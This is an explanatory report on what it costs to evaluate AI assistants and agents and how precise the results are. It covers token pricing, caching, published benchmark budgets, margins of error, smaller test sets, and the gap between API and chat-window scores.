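Checking and running each cost about $3,000, and drafting costs little by comparison. Skipping the checking would save the shop less than $1,500, because it would then have to run all 900 drafts, which adds about $1,517 to the running costs. A third of the test cases would also be faulty. If the assistant passed 80% of the sound cases and 40% of the faulty ones, its score would be 67% instead of 80%, even though it would serve customers just as well. More drafts from the same model wouldn't help, because a third of those would be faulty too.

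The shop pays once to draft and check the cases, but it pays to run them every time it changes the assistant. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, similarly distinguish the fixed cost of designing an agent from the variable cost of each use. If the shop tested one new version a month with five repeats, it would pay about $759 each time, or about $9,100 a year, which is three times what it paid for the cases.

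### Why long conversations are expensive

A model keeps no information from one call to the next, so each time the customer writes, the shop's software has to send the instructions and the whole conversation again. The shop pays for all of it as input.

In the example, the assistant's first call contains 4,000 tokens, mostly instructions, the returns policy and descriptions of the tools. Each later call contains 500 tokens more than the one before, because it includes another message, another reply and some order data. Over T turns, the input comes to

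4,000 × T + 500 × T(T − 1)/2 tokens.

For eight turns, that is 32,000 + 14,000 = 46,000 input tokens. Only 7,500 of them are distinct, so the shop pays for each one about six times on average. The last term grows with the square of the number of turns, so a conversation twice as long, with 16 turns, needs 124,000 input tokens, or 2.7 times as many. The example also assumes one call per turn. If the assistant decides to look up an order, it needs another call to read the result, and the shop pays for the conversation again.

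The effect is much larger for agents that work alone for many steps. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked agents to get the software behind published research papers running on a fresh machine. The most successful model, GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged about 45 steps, 2.12 million input tokens and 30,700 output tokens per task. At the shop's assumed prices, one task would cost about $6.80, with more than 90% of that for input. The model used an average of 2.69 million tokens on failed tasks and 1.63 million on solved ones, so failed tasks can cost an evaluator more than solved ones.

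Judging becomes expensive in the same way if the judge marks every step. If the shop's judge read 2,000 tokens of criteria plus the conversation so far after each of the eight replies, its cost would rise from about $0.02 to $0.14 per run, nearly as much as the assistant's. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) calls this cost the most severe practical limit on thorough agent testing, and repeats an estimate that evaluation can take 10% to 15% of an organisation's budget for language models in live use. It gives no measurements of its own for that share, which must depend heavily on how busy the product is.

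Prompt caching can cut much of this cost. The provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and prices models, lists a 90% discount for reading stored text and a 25% premium for storing it. At those rates, the cost of the assistant's part of a run would fall from $0.162 to about $0.064. If the shop also cached the simulated user's calls, the 12,000 runs would cost about $1,340 instead of $3,035, provided each call came while the text was still stored. Unlike most ways of saving money, caching does not make the test less valid. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, notes that it changes price and speed but not the prompts or the scoring.

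### How realistic the assumed prices are

Prices of $3 and $15 were mid-range in the second half of 2026. In August, *TraceBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find the causes of events in data over time, used prices of $2 and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and $0.30 and $1.20 for MiniMax M2.7. In September, Artificial Analysis listed $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. With the same number of tokens and no caching, the shop's 12,000 runs would cost about $295 at MiniMax's prices and $10,100 at Astra's.

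However, models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sol, but on the firm's general index it cost only about 60% more per task at the highest effort setting, because it used fewer tokens. On the firm's coding index it cost about 15% more. The shop would learn more about its likely bill by running 20 conversations than by reading price lists.

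One reason for these differences is reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer, which providers charge for as output. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 write 258 test cases in Alloy, a language for describing software designs precisely. They paid $4.20 with a prompt that contained no examples and $3.56 with a much longer prompt that contained several. They attribute the difference to the extra reasoning GPT-5 did when it had no examples. The longer prompt also raised the share of valid cases from 46% to 96%.

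The shop's budget doesn't include reasoning. If the assistant wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the 12,000 runs would cost another $1,440. The shop can reduce reasoning for the test, but only if it will do the same in the live product, because otherwise it would be testing a cheaper assistant than the one its customers will get.

### What evaluators have paid

Testing language models was already expensive before agents appeared. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article published in April on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, lists many of the large bills. HELM, a broad set of tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost between $85 and $10,926 in API fees per commercial model. Testing all 30 models cost roughly $100,000, including computing time for the models that the researchers ran themselves. Most of that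 money was spent on single questions with single answers.

Testing agents has made each case more expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares agents on tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. Its researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, an average of $1.84 per run. On GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, one pass through all the tasks cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the scaffold.

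PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With OpenAI's o1 model, the agent's API calls cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading with a smaller model cost another $66 per paper, which brought the total to about $9,300. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, about twice as much as running the agent.

Newer reported costs are similar. *EarlyEval* (2026), published in September, took costs from a public leaderboard of coding agents. One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, cost several hundred dollars. One pass over a related test with images cost more than $1,000 for two of three leading models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of running its whole index at about $500 for GPT-5.5 on low effort and $4,800 for Claude Opus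 4.7 on maximum effort.

| Evaluation | Date of the figures | What the money bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 2022 | one commercial model, 42 sets of tasks | $85 to $10,926 |
| HAL | April 2026 | 9 models on 9 benchmarks, 21,730 runs | about $40,000 |
| GAIA | April 2026 | one agent, all tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | April 2026 | one agent, 20 papers, with marking | about $9,500 |
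| Artificial Analysis index | April 2026 | one model, all tests | about $500 to $4,800 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | September 2026 | one agent, one pass | over $2,200 at most |

The share of the cost that goes to judging varies too much for a rule of thumb. *PiSAs* (2026), a July study of whether agents that serve several people keep each person's information separate, covered 6,480 runs. The judges made about 5.6 times as many calls as the systems under test, yet judging was not the main expense. On the most expensive task, running the systems cost $322.50 of the $365.56 total. Each task had the same number of cases, but tasks with long histories cost far more, so a shop that multiplies the cost of a short order-status chat by 12,000 would underestimate its bill if disputes run longer.

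Published figures are rarely comparable. The GAIA maximum leaves out caching. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, includes caching in its cost estimates for the agents but not for the judges. *BABA-Bench* applies current prices to the tokens from 141 runs per model and warns that the results are not actual bills. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a November survey of agents in the physical world, adds that some published budgets may leave out attempts that researchers rejected or abandoned before the final run. Actual spending is therefore often higher than the published figure.

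More expensive agents don't reliably score higher. On a web-browsing benchmark in the HAL data, one agent scored 40% at a cost of $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171. Kapoor and colleagues reran published coding agents on 164 short programming problems and compared them with simple alternatives, such as calling the model again when its code failed a test. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than retrying, and one agent cost more than 50 times as much. They argue that evaluators should report cost alongside accuracy, since anyone can raise accuracy by paying for more attempts.

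Cost also affects how well a lab score predicts the assistant's performance in the shop. An assistant that drafts five replies and picks the best may score well in the lab, but if the shop will pay for only one draft per customer, that score doesn't measure the version it will run.

### What evaluators cut to save money

Evaluators on a budget can cut repeat runs, test cases, checking or realism. They often cut repeat runs first, because a single run still produces a complete table of scores.

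In their tests of ASTRAL, Ugarte and colleagues repeated only the comparison of judges, partly to save money and partly because the other experiments already used many requests. Using many requests averages out much of the randomness, but a small difference can still be due to chance. Across seven models, one version of ASTRAL found 1,126 failures and another found 1,121. In the repeated experiment, the number of unsafe replies the best judge caught typically changed by about four between runs, so a gap of five could easily disappear or reverse. Ugarte and colleagues sensibly describe the two versions as similar.

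Cunha and Macedo ran GPT-5 three times on the Alloy task, and the share of valid cases stayed close to 96%. They ran the other models only once, explaining that more repeats would have raised costs significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81%, and GPT-5's lead is probably too large to be luck, but one run doesn't show how much Gemini's score varies. At the prices they report, two more runs of each of the three other models in their results table would have cost about $18, so they may have been limited more by time than by money. Unlike the shop, they could use a program to check every case against a known correct answer, so they didn't have to pay people to read hundreds of drafts.

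*OSWorld-Pro* gives a better argument for running its judges only once. In early trials, their average scores differed by no more than 0.6% across three runs. It also runs each agent model once, following an older benchmark. It suggests that the older benchmark did so because a run can cost thousands of dollars and because results should vary little over more than 300 tasks, though this low variation was expected rather than measured. A shop could repeat a small sample of its assistant's tests, as *OSWorld-Pro* did with its judges, before deciding that repeats are unnecessary.

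A single run can overstate how reliably an agent succeeds. The Hugging Face article cites an agent that succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run of τ-bench, which includes simulated customer service, but on only 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running every HAL test eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. HAL's researchers have paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

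Evaluators who repeat their runs may still vary the situation too little. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a robotics benchmark that gives each agent three attempts at a task but starts every attempt from the same scene. The repeats measure how much the agent's behavior varies in that scene, but not how it would perform in others. Likewise, running one dispute five times would show the shop how consistent the assistant is on that dispute, but not how it would handle other customers' disputes.

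Some evaluators can't build more cases, however many times they run each one. DeployBench has 51 tasks because each one required setting up a paper's software by hand, choosing an experiment that would prove it worked, and writing a program to check the result. The two best models scored 51.0% and 47.1%, a difference of only two tasks. Having a model draft the tasks wouldn't have helped much, because most of the work was making sure that each task was possible and its checker was correct.

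Making a test less realistic damages its forecast more than other ways of saving money, because extra cases can't make up for the lost realism. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench that doesn't run the agent's code. It halves the cost of the agent's work and cuts marking to $10 per paper, but it no longer shows whether the code works. The shop could save money in a similar way by sending the assistant one message and marking only the first reply. The assistant's part would cost $0.015 per run instead of $0.162, and the shop wouldn't need a simulated user. Running the test would cost less than a fifth as much, but the shop wouldn't find out whether customers' problems get solved.

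Limited budgets therefore lead evaluators to use short, self-contained questions, which are usually the least like real use. Tests made of these questions are also the easiest to cut down. The Hugging Face article reports that researchers have reduced the computing for fixed question sets by 100 to 200 times with nearly the same ranking of models, but have managed only 2 to 3.5 times for tests of agents. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial run can also miss whole types of task.

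### Who can still afford independent tests

A shop can probably afford $6,000 to test a product it depends on. Outsiders who want to check an AI company's claims have a harder time, because they have to test many models and get no revenue from the results. According to the Hugging Face article, comparing six models on PaperBench with three runs each would cost more than $150,000. The article argues that money now often limits academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists before technical ability does, and that evaluation is becoming concentrated in the companies that build the models.

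Some independent evaluators get free access to models. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and used $600,000 worth of credits. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that METR wasn't paying for the tokens and that nobody noticed for weeks. Free access on that scale makes serious outside testing possible, but it also makes the evaluator dependent on the provider. Tokens are only part of the expense. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026.

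Falling AI prices are the best reason to expect testing to cost less. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the same held for customer service, the shop's $3,035 of runs would cost about $233 a year later. The employee's 75 hours of checking would still cost $3,000, more than nine-tenths of the new budget.

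Independent evaluators benefit less from cheaper tokens, because they usually want to test the newest models on the hardest tasks. Evaluating the most expensive model in HELM cost $10,926 in 2022, and evaluating one agent on PaperBench costs nearly as much. Cheaper tokens have let evaluators set longer tasks, which have used up much of the saving.

The Hugging Face article mainly recommends sharing results to avoid paying for the same test twice. An AI company, a university group and an auditor may all run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only a single percentage. If they published each prompt, reply and mark in a common format, others could reanalyse the results or spend their money on new tests. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, provides such a format and tools to convert existing records into it. The article predicts that using each expensive result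 twice would save more than all methods of shrinking tests combined. It offers no calculation for this, and using results twice would only halve the bill, while the best methods for shrinking agent tests already cut costs by at least half. However, the two kinds of saving multiply when combined, and sharing doesn't require anybody to drop test cases.

Shared records can't fully replace independent tests. If the only complete records come from the company that built the model, outsiders can check its scoring but not whether it ran the test fairly, so someone else still has to pay for at least a sample of new runs. Records also go out of date when the model or scaffold changes.

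The shop could use shared results to narrow a dozen candidate models to two or three, but it would have to test for itself how its assistant handles its returns policy, because nobody else has. If it keeps all 12,000 conversations and later finds that the judge was too lenient, it can have them marked again for $270 without rerunning the assistant.

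## How many test cases to run, and what more of them cannot fix

The shop's 12,000 conversations all start from the same 600 test cases. Six hundred cases are probably more than enough to estimate an overall pass rate, but ruling out a rare and serious mistake takes tens of thousands.

### The margin of error of a pass rate

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The pass rate on the whole pool is U, so the sampling error is L − U.

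Count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, and suppose the assistant would pass a share p of the pool. A randomly drawn case then differs from the average by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. The variance is the average squared difference:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging n independent cases divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error:

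standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In about 95% of samples, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of U. If we treat the shop's 600 cases as one random sample, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.16/600), or 1.63 points, which gives a 95% margin of ±3.2 points. With 6,000 cases, the margin would be ±1.0 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The shop fixed the number of cases of each type at 200, which narrows the margin slightly, to ±3.0 points. For disputes alone the margin is ±6.8 points, because only 200 cases are disputes. A shop that worries mainly about disputes should therefore add dispute cases instead of adding cases of every type.

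### When the gap is larger than the margin

The margin covers only sampling error. Suppose the lab score is also 5 points too high because the test messages are clearer than customers' own. The root-mean-square error combines the two errors into one typical size:

total error = √(standard error² + systematic gap²).

| Test cases | 95% margin | Total error with a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 6.4 points |
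| 600 | ±3.2 points | 5.3 points |
| 6,000 | ±1.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 60,000 | ±0.3 points | 5.0 points |

Going from 600 to 6,000 cases multiplies the running cost by ten, and writing and checking the new cases would cost about $27,000, but the error falls only from 5.3 points to 5.0. If the shop kept its 600 cases and reduced the gap from 5 points to 4, the error would fall to 4.3. The standard error is as large as a 5-point gap at 64 cases, and with more cases than that, the gap is the larger source of error.

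A bigger test can also be more misleading. If lab and field performance differ by 5 points, the 95% interval around a lab score from 600 cases contains the true field performance only about 14% of the time. With 6,000 cases it almost never does, because the interval is narrower but still centred on the lab score.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found a similar problem in real data when evaluators ignore errors that come from the scoring. Ordinary 95% intervals computed from Chatbot Arena data contained the right value less often as the number of cases grew, because the usual formula leaves out the effects of the choice of LLM judge and the wording of its instructions. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included these effects.

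The 5-point gap is an assumption, but not an extreme one. Wang and colleagues got scores that averaged 3.4 points higher through the API than through the chat window. That difference comes from the running environment alone and doesn't include any effect of different inputs, users or scoring.

### Cases that share a source

The formula for the standard error also assumes that the cases are independent, and often they aren't. The DROP reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

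Survey statisticians describe the loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of cases from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results on cases from the same source. Suppose the shop's engineers thought of 60 situations and had a model write ten versions of each. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the margin grows from ±3.2 to ±6.2 points. The 600 cases would give about as much precision as 160 independent ones.

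Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when test problems share templates. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a set of arithmetic problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another. With 100 problems from ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value only 51% of the time. Drawing ten problems instead of five from each of the same templates would reduce the variation by only about 2%.

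The correlation was much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs come from 12 software projects. Even there, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. Qiu could predict this loss fairly well for a typical new system from the published results of three earlier ones. A team that keeps its old results can therefore estimate how many sources it needs before paying for another test.

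This matters most for generated test cases, because a model can easily write ten more versions of the same complaint. It also shows why a margin of error can't include the whole gap between lab and field. When all 40 tasks came from one project, Qiu could not use them to estimate how much results vary between projects, and intervals based on those tasks alone never contained the right value. The shop has the same problem if one team writes all of its cases, because the results can't show how different the score would be on messages from anyone else, including customers.

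### When to run the same case again

The variance of a pass rate has two parts. Between-case variance arises because some cases are harder than others, and within-case variance arises because results differ from run to run. If the shop runs each of n cases k times, the variance of the average is

(between-case variance + within-case variance / k) / n.

Repeating each case reduces only the within-case variance. Suppose the shop's 0.16 variance from above consists of 0.12 between cases and 0.04 within them. Running each case five times, for 3,000 conversations in total, narrows the margin from ±3.2 points to ±2.9, and even unlimited repeats would leave it at ±2.8. If the shop used those 3,000 conversations to test 3,000 different cases, the margin would be ±1.4.

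The comparison is closer once the shop counts the cost of writing cases. Running all 600 cases a second time costs about $150 and adds as much precision as 86 new cases, which would cost about $450 to write, check and run. But each further repeat adds less precision, and the shop can reuse new cases every time it changes the assistant. After two or three runs of each case, the shop would usually do better to write new ones.

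Repeats help more when a model is less consistent. In an example from Miller, the within-case variance is twice the between-case variance, so running each case twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Evaluators still can't count the repeats as extra cases. If the shop treated 3,000 conversations from 600 cases as 3,000 independent results, it would report a margin of ±1.4 points when the real one is ±2.9.

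Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, because doing so can change the average score and even increase the variance between cases.

The shop has to run each case several times if it wants to know how consistent the assistant is. A pass rate of 80% could mean that the assistant succeeds 80% of the time on every case, or that it always succeeds on 80% of cases and always fails on the rest. Running each case once can't distinguish these two situations, however many cases there are. If the shop ran each case five times, the assistant would succeed every time on 33% of cases in the first situation and 80% in the second. The difference matters when everyone should get the same answer, for example about whether customers can return an opened box.

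*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that required agents to use online tools, and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. The best models solved about half the tasks by this standard. Their success rate on single attempts was 7 to 8 percentage points higher. The tools returned recorded results, so the agents faced the same data on every attempt. The models could be less consistent with live data that changes between attempts.

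### Comparing two models on the same cases

Most tests are used to compare two versions of something. Suppose one model passes 480 of the shop's 600 cases (80%) and another passes 456 (76%). If the shop treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference is 4 points with a margin of error of ±4.7 points, so it could easily be due to luck.

But both models answered the same 600 messages, so neither had an easier test. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

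Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to pass and fail the same cases, and the larger it is, the more precise the comparison. Suppose 60 cases were passed only by A and 36 only by B, while the models got the same result on the other 504. The variance of the difference is then the share of cases on which they disagreed minus the square of the difference in scores, or 0.16 − 0.04² = 0.1584. Dividing by 600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.6 points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±3.2 points. The shop can now be fairly confident that A is better on cases like these, without having run any more of them.

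Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made this kind of paired comparison for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the variance of the difference was about the same as the variance of one model's score, as in the shop's example. A reader who knows only the scores and the number of cases can use this rule to judge roughly whether a published difference is more than noise.

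Wang also found that repeats are much more useful in paired comparisons. The difficulty of the cases largely cancels out, so most of the remaining variation comes from differences between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeats may therefore be a better use of the shop's money when it is choosing between two sets of instructions for the same model than when it is estimating a pass rate. Wang's results come only from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and they don't account for related cases.

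A precise comparison can still favour the wrong model. Pairing reduces the sampling error in L₁ − L₂ but not g₁ − g₂, the difference between the two models' systematic gaps. Wang and colleagues measured a difference between ChatGPT's API and its chat window that was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API. A gap of that size in only one of two candidates could cancel a lead of one model version.

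### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Some mistakes matter even if they almost never happen, such as showing one customer another customer's address. The shop may run all 600 cases without seeing this mistake, but the failure rate could still be above zero.

If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. For small q, (1 − q)ⁿ is close to e^(−nq), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is approximately

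q = 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 600 clean cases, the shop can rule out only failure rates above 0.5%, or one conversation in 200. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean cases. If one of those cases fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the shop would need roughly 47,000 cases in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to one in 10,000.

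Running the 600 cases 50 times each would also produce 30,000 conversations, but it wouldn't support the same conclusion. The failure might occur only when two customers have the same name, and perhaps none of the 600 cases includes that. Even 30,000 different cases bound the failure rate only for messages like those in the test. If no customers in the test share a name, the bound doesn't apply to cases where they do.

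Live use would reveal such failures sooner than most tests. A shop with 20,000 conversations a month reaches 30,000 in six weeks, and if one conversation in 10,000 failed, it would have about two failures a month. Before release, it makes more sense to search for the failure deliberately, as Sorokin and colleagues did with their driving assistants, because a search can find it with far fewer cases.

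### Smaller test sets

Many researchers have worked on the opposite problem of getting nearly the same result from fewer cases. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied HELM, which then ranked models on about 65,000 examples. Their method, Flash-HELM, first tests each model on a few examples to find its approximate rank, then tests only the models near the top on more. This method produced the 100- to 200-fold saving on fixed question sets.

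HELM groups its examples into 16 scenarios, such as question answering and summarisation. Perlitz and colleagues found that using fewer examples in each scenario made little difference, but a different choice of scenarios would probably have changed the ranking and the winner. They advise against saving money by dropping whole datasets. The shop is therefore better off spreading its test cases across many types than concentrating them in a few.

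Other methods use item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In a common version,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Researchers use the results of earlier models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They then choose a small, representative set of questions, give those to a new model, estimate its ability, and predict its score on the rest. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 method, used this approach to reduce MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. A later method, metabench, reduced six benchmarks from 28,659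 questions to 858.

Agent benchmarks can be shortened much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails do little to separate agents. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The agents' ranking on the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on the full benchmark, while the correlation for random selections of the same size was sometimes as low as 0.54.

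The filter preserves rankings much better than scores, and Ndzomga advises against using it when someone needs an absolute success rate. It also needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and it fails when too few tasks are of medium difficulty. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, only four of 65 tasks qualified. As agents improve, tasks of medium difficulty last year may be easy now.

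Very small tests are unreliable for comparing models with similar scores. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) counted a comparison as reliable if the small test ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no method of choosing the questions could reliably rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Comparing similar models often took as many as 250 questions, and at that size choosing questions at random worked about as well as the specialized methods.

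New models are a more serious problem, because these methods learn from old ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 questions per model. In one experiment, the methods learned from a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In another, they learned from the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%.

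| Method | Average error, models similar to earlier ones | Average error, models better than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Item response theory, as in tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

Regression was one of the best methods for familiar kinds of model but one of the worst for stronger ones. The method in the last row predicts a model's results on the questions it didn't answer, then corrects for the prediction errors on the questions it did answer. For stronger models, it was the only method that beat a random sample of 50 questions on average. Doubling the random sample to 100 questions worked even better, with an error of 3.1 points. In Zhang and colleagues' own averages for familiar models,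 the error was 2.7 points with the best method on 50 questions and 3.3 with 100 random questions. This doesn't support their statement that twice as much random data beats every method for familiar models too.

Newer methods are better but still need past results. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) got smaller errors with a more flexible regression and a better way to choose questions, except when they had very little data on earlier models, as is the case for a company with its own new test.

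Random selection may be good enough for such a shop, with one precaution. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of selecting test cases on 70 benchmarks. When 10% of the cases were kept, random selection had an average error of 3.2 points on text benchmarks and 5.5 on agent benchmarks, slightly better than tinyBenchmarks on both. But a few random selections were far off. Models tend to do well on the same cases, so an unusually easy selection raises all their scores together, and testing more models doesn't average this out. The paper's precaution is to draw many random selections and keep the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average on a larger pool. This reduced the average errors to 2.7 and 4.8 points.

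All these studies judge a small test by how well it reproduces the result of the full one. If R is the result from the smaller test, its distance from field performance is

R − F = (R − L) + (L − F).

The methods reduce R − L, the difference between the small test and the full test. Even a perfect method would leave the shop with the same lab score and the same gap as before. Some methods also make the content less like real use. Order-status questions make up 60% of the shop's messages, but nearly every model answers them correctly, so the shop would drop many of them if it kept only cases of medium difficulty. The remaining cases might rank models well, but their pass rate would be a poor forecast of performance in real use.

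A smaller test is most useful when it makes a more realistic test practical. Chat windows are slow to test, and Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. They used metabench's 858 questions because the full set would have been impractical to run repeatedly at that rate. The smaller set let them test the products people use and measure a gap they could not have found by asking more questions through the API.

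## Running the tests: the API, the scaffold and the finished product

The shop's engineers can run their 600 test cases on the bare model through the API, on a test copy of the assistant, or on the assistant that customers use. The bare model is the easiest to test, but it is only one part of the system that answers customers.

### What sits between the message and the reply

When a customer writes, the shop's software first decides which model gets the message. This step, called routing, might send simple questions to a cheap model and disputes to a better one. The software then adds instructions that the customer never sees, anything it has stored about earlier conversations, and documents it has looked up, such as the returns policy (this lookup is called retrieval). The model may use tools, for example to find an order, and a filter may block or change the reply before the customer sees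 it.

| Layer | In the shop's assistant | In an API test of the bare model |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | software picks a model for each message | the tester picks one model |
| Hidden instructions | the shop's rules and tone | only what the tester adds |
| Memory | the customer's earlier conversations | empty unless the tester fills it |
| Retrieval | returns policy, product pages | missing unless the tester supplies the documents |
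| Model and settings | the version and reasoning effort the shop pays for | included, though the settings may differ |
| Tools | live orders, refunds | missing unless the tester connects them |
| Filters | the shop's and the provider's | at most the provider's |

Even the "bare model" may come with extra layers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government service for comparing models, points out that outsiders can't verify whether a company's API adds its own routing, processing or tools.

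### The same questions through the API and the chat window

Wang and colleagues measured how much some of these layers matter in finished products. They tested seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. They sent identical prompts to each system and to its closest match in the provider's API.

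The prompts came from nine benchmarks. Six of them, shortened with metabench, cover general knowledge and reasoning. BBQ tests for social bias, and AA-Omniscience contains expert factual questions. AITA uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each post has a second version in which the writer is in the wrong, and a model fails if it sides with the writer in both versions.

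The researchers' software typed each prompt into the chat window and repeated the whole test five times. Once every session was ready, it submitted the prompt to all of them within seconds, so that a model update couldn't affect only the chat window or only the API. The researchers turned off memory, personalisation and tools where they could. They couldn't turn off Gemini's web search, so they asked Gemini not to use it, both in the chat window and in the API. Any remaining gap had to come from layers that users can't control, such as hidden instructions, or from a difference in the model itself.

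Accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chat window (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the chat window, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points. They were also less consistent there. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

The average hides large differences between the 63 combinations of system and benchmark:

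| System | Benchmark | API | Chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | AITA | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | WinoGrande (what a sentence refers to) | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 88.3% | 91.3% |

AITA accounts for a good part of the average gap. The mean gap on the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points. A chatbot's replies to someone asking for moral support may therefore be quite different from what you would expect from the API scores, but its help with arithmetic probably won't be.

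Some pairs of models also swapped places between the two sets of scores, which the rank correlation of 0.52 doesn't show. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost 90.8% to 93.9% in the chat window. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet led the smaller Haiku by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 in the chat window. That deficit is less than one question out of 133, so it is safer to say that Sonnet's lead disappeared.

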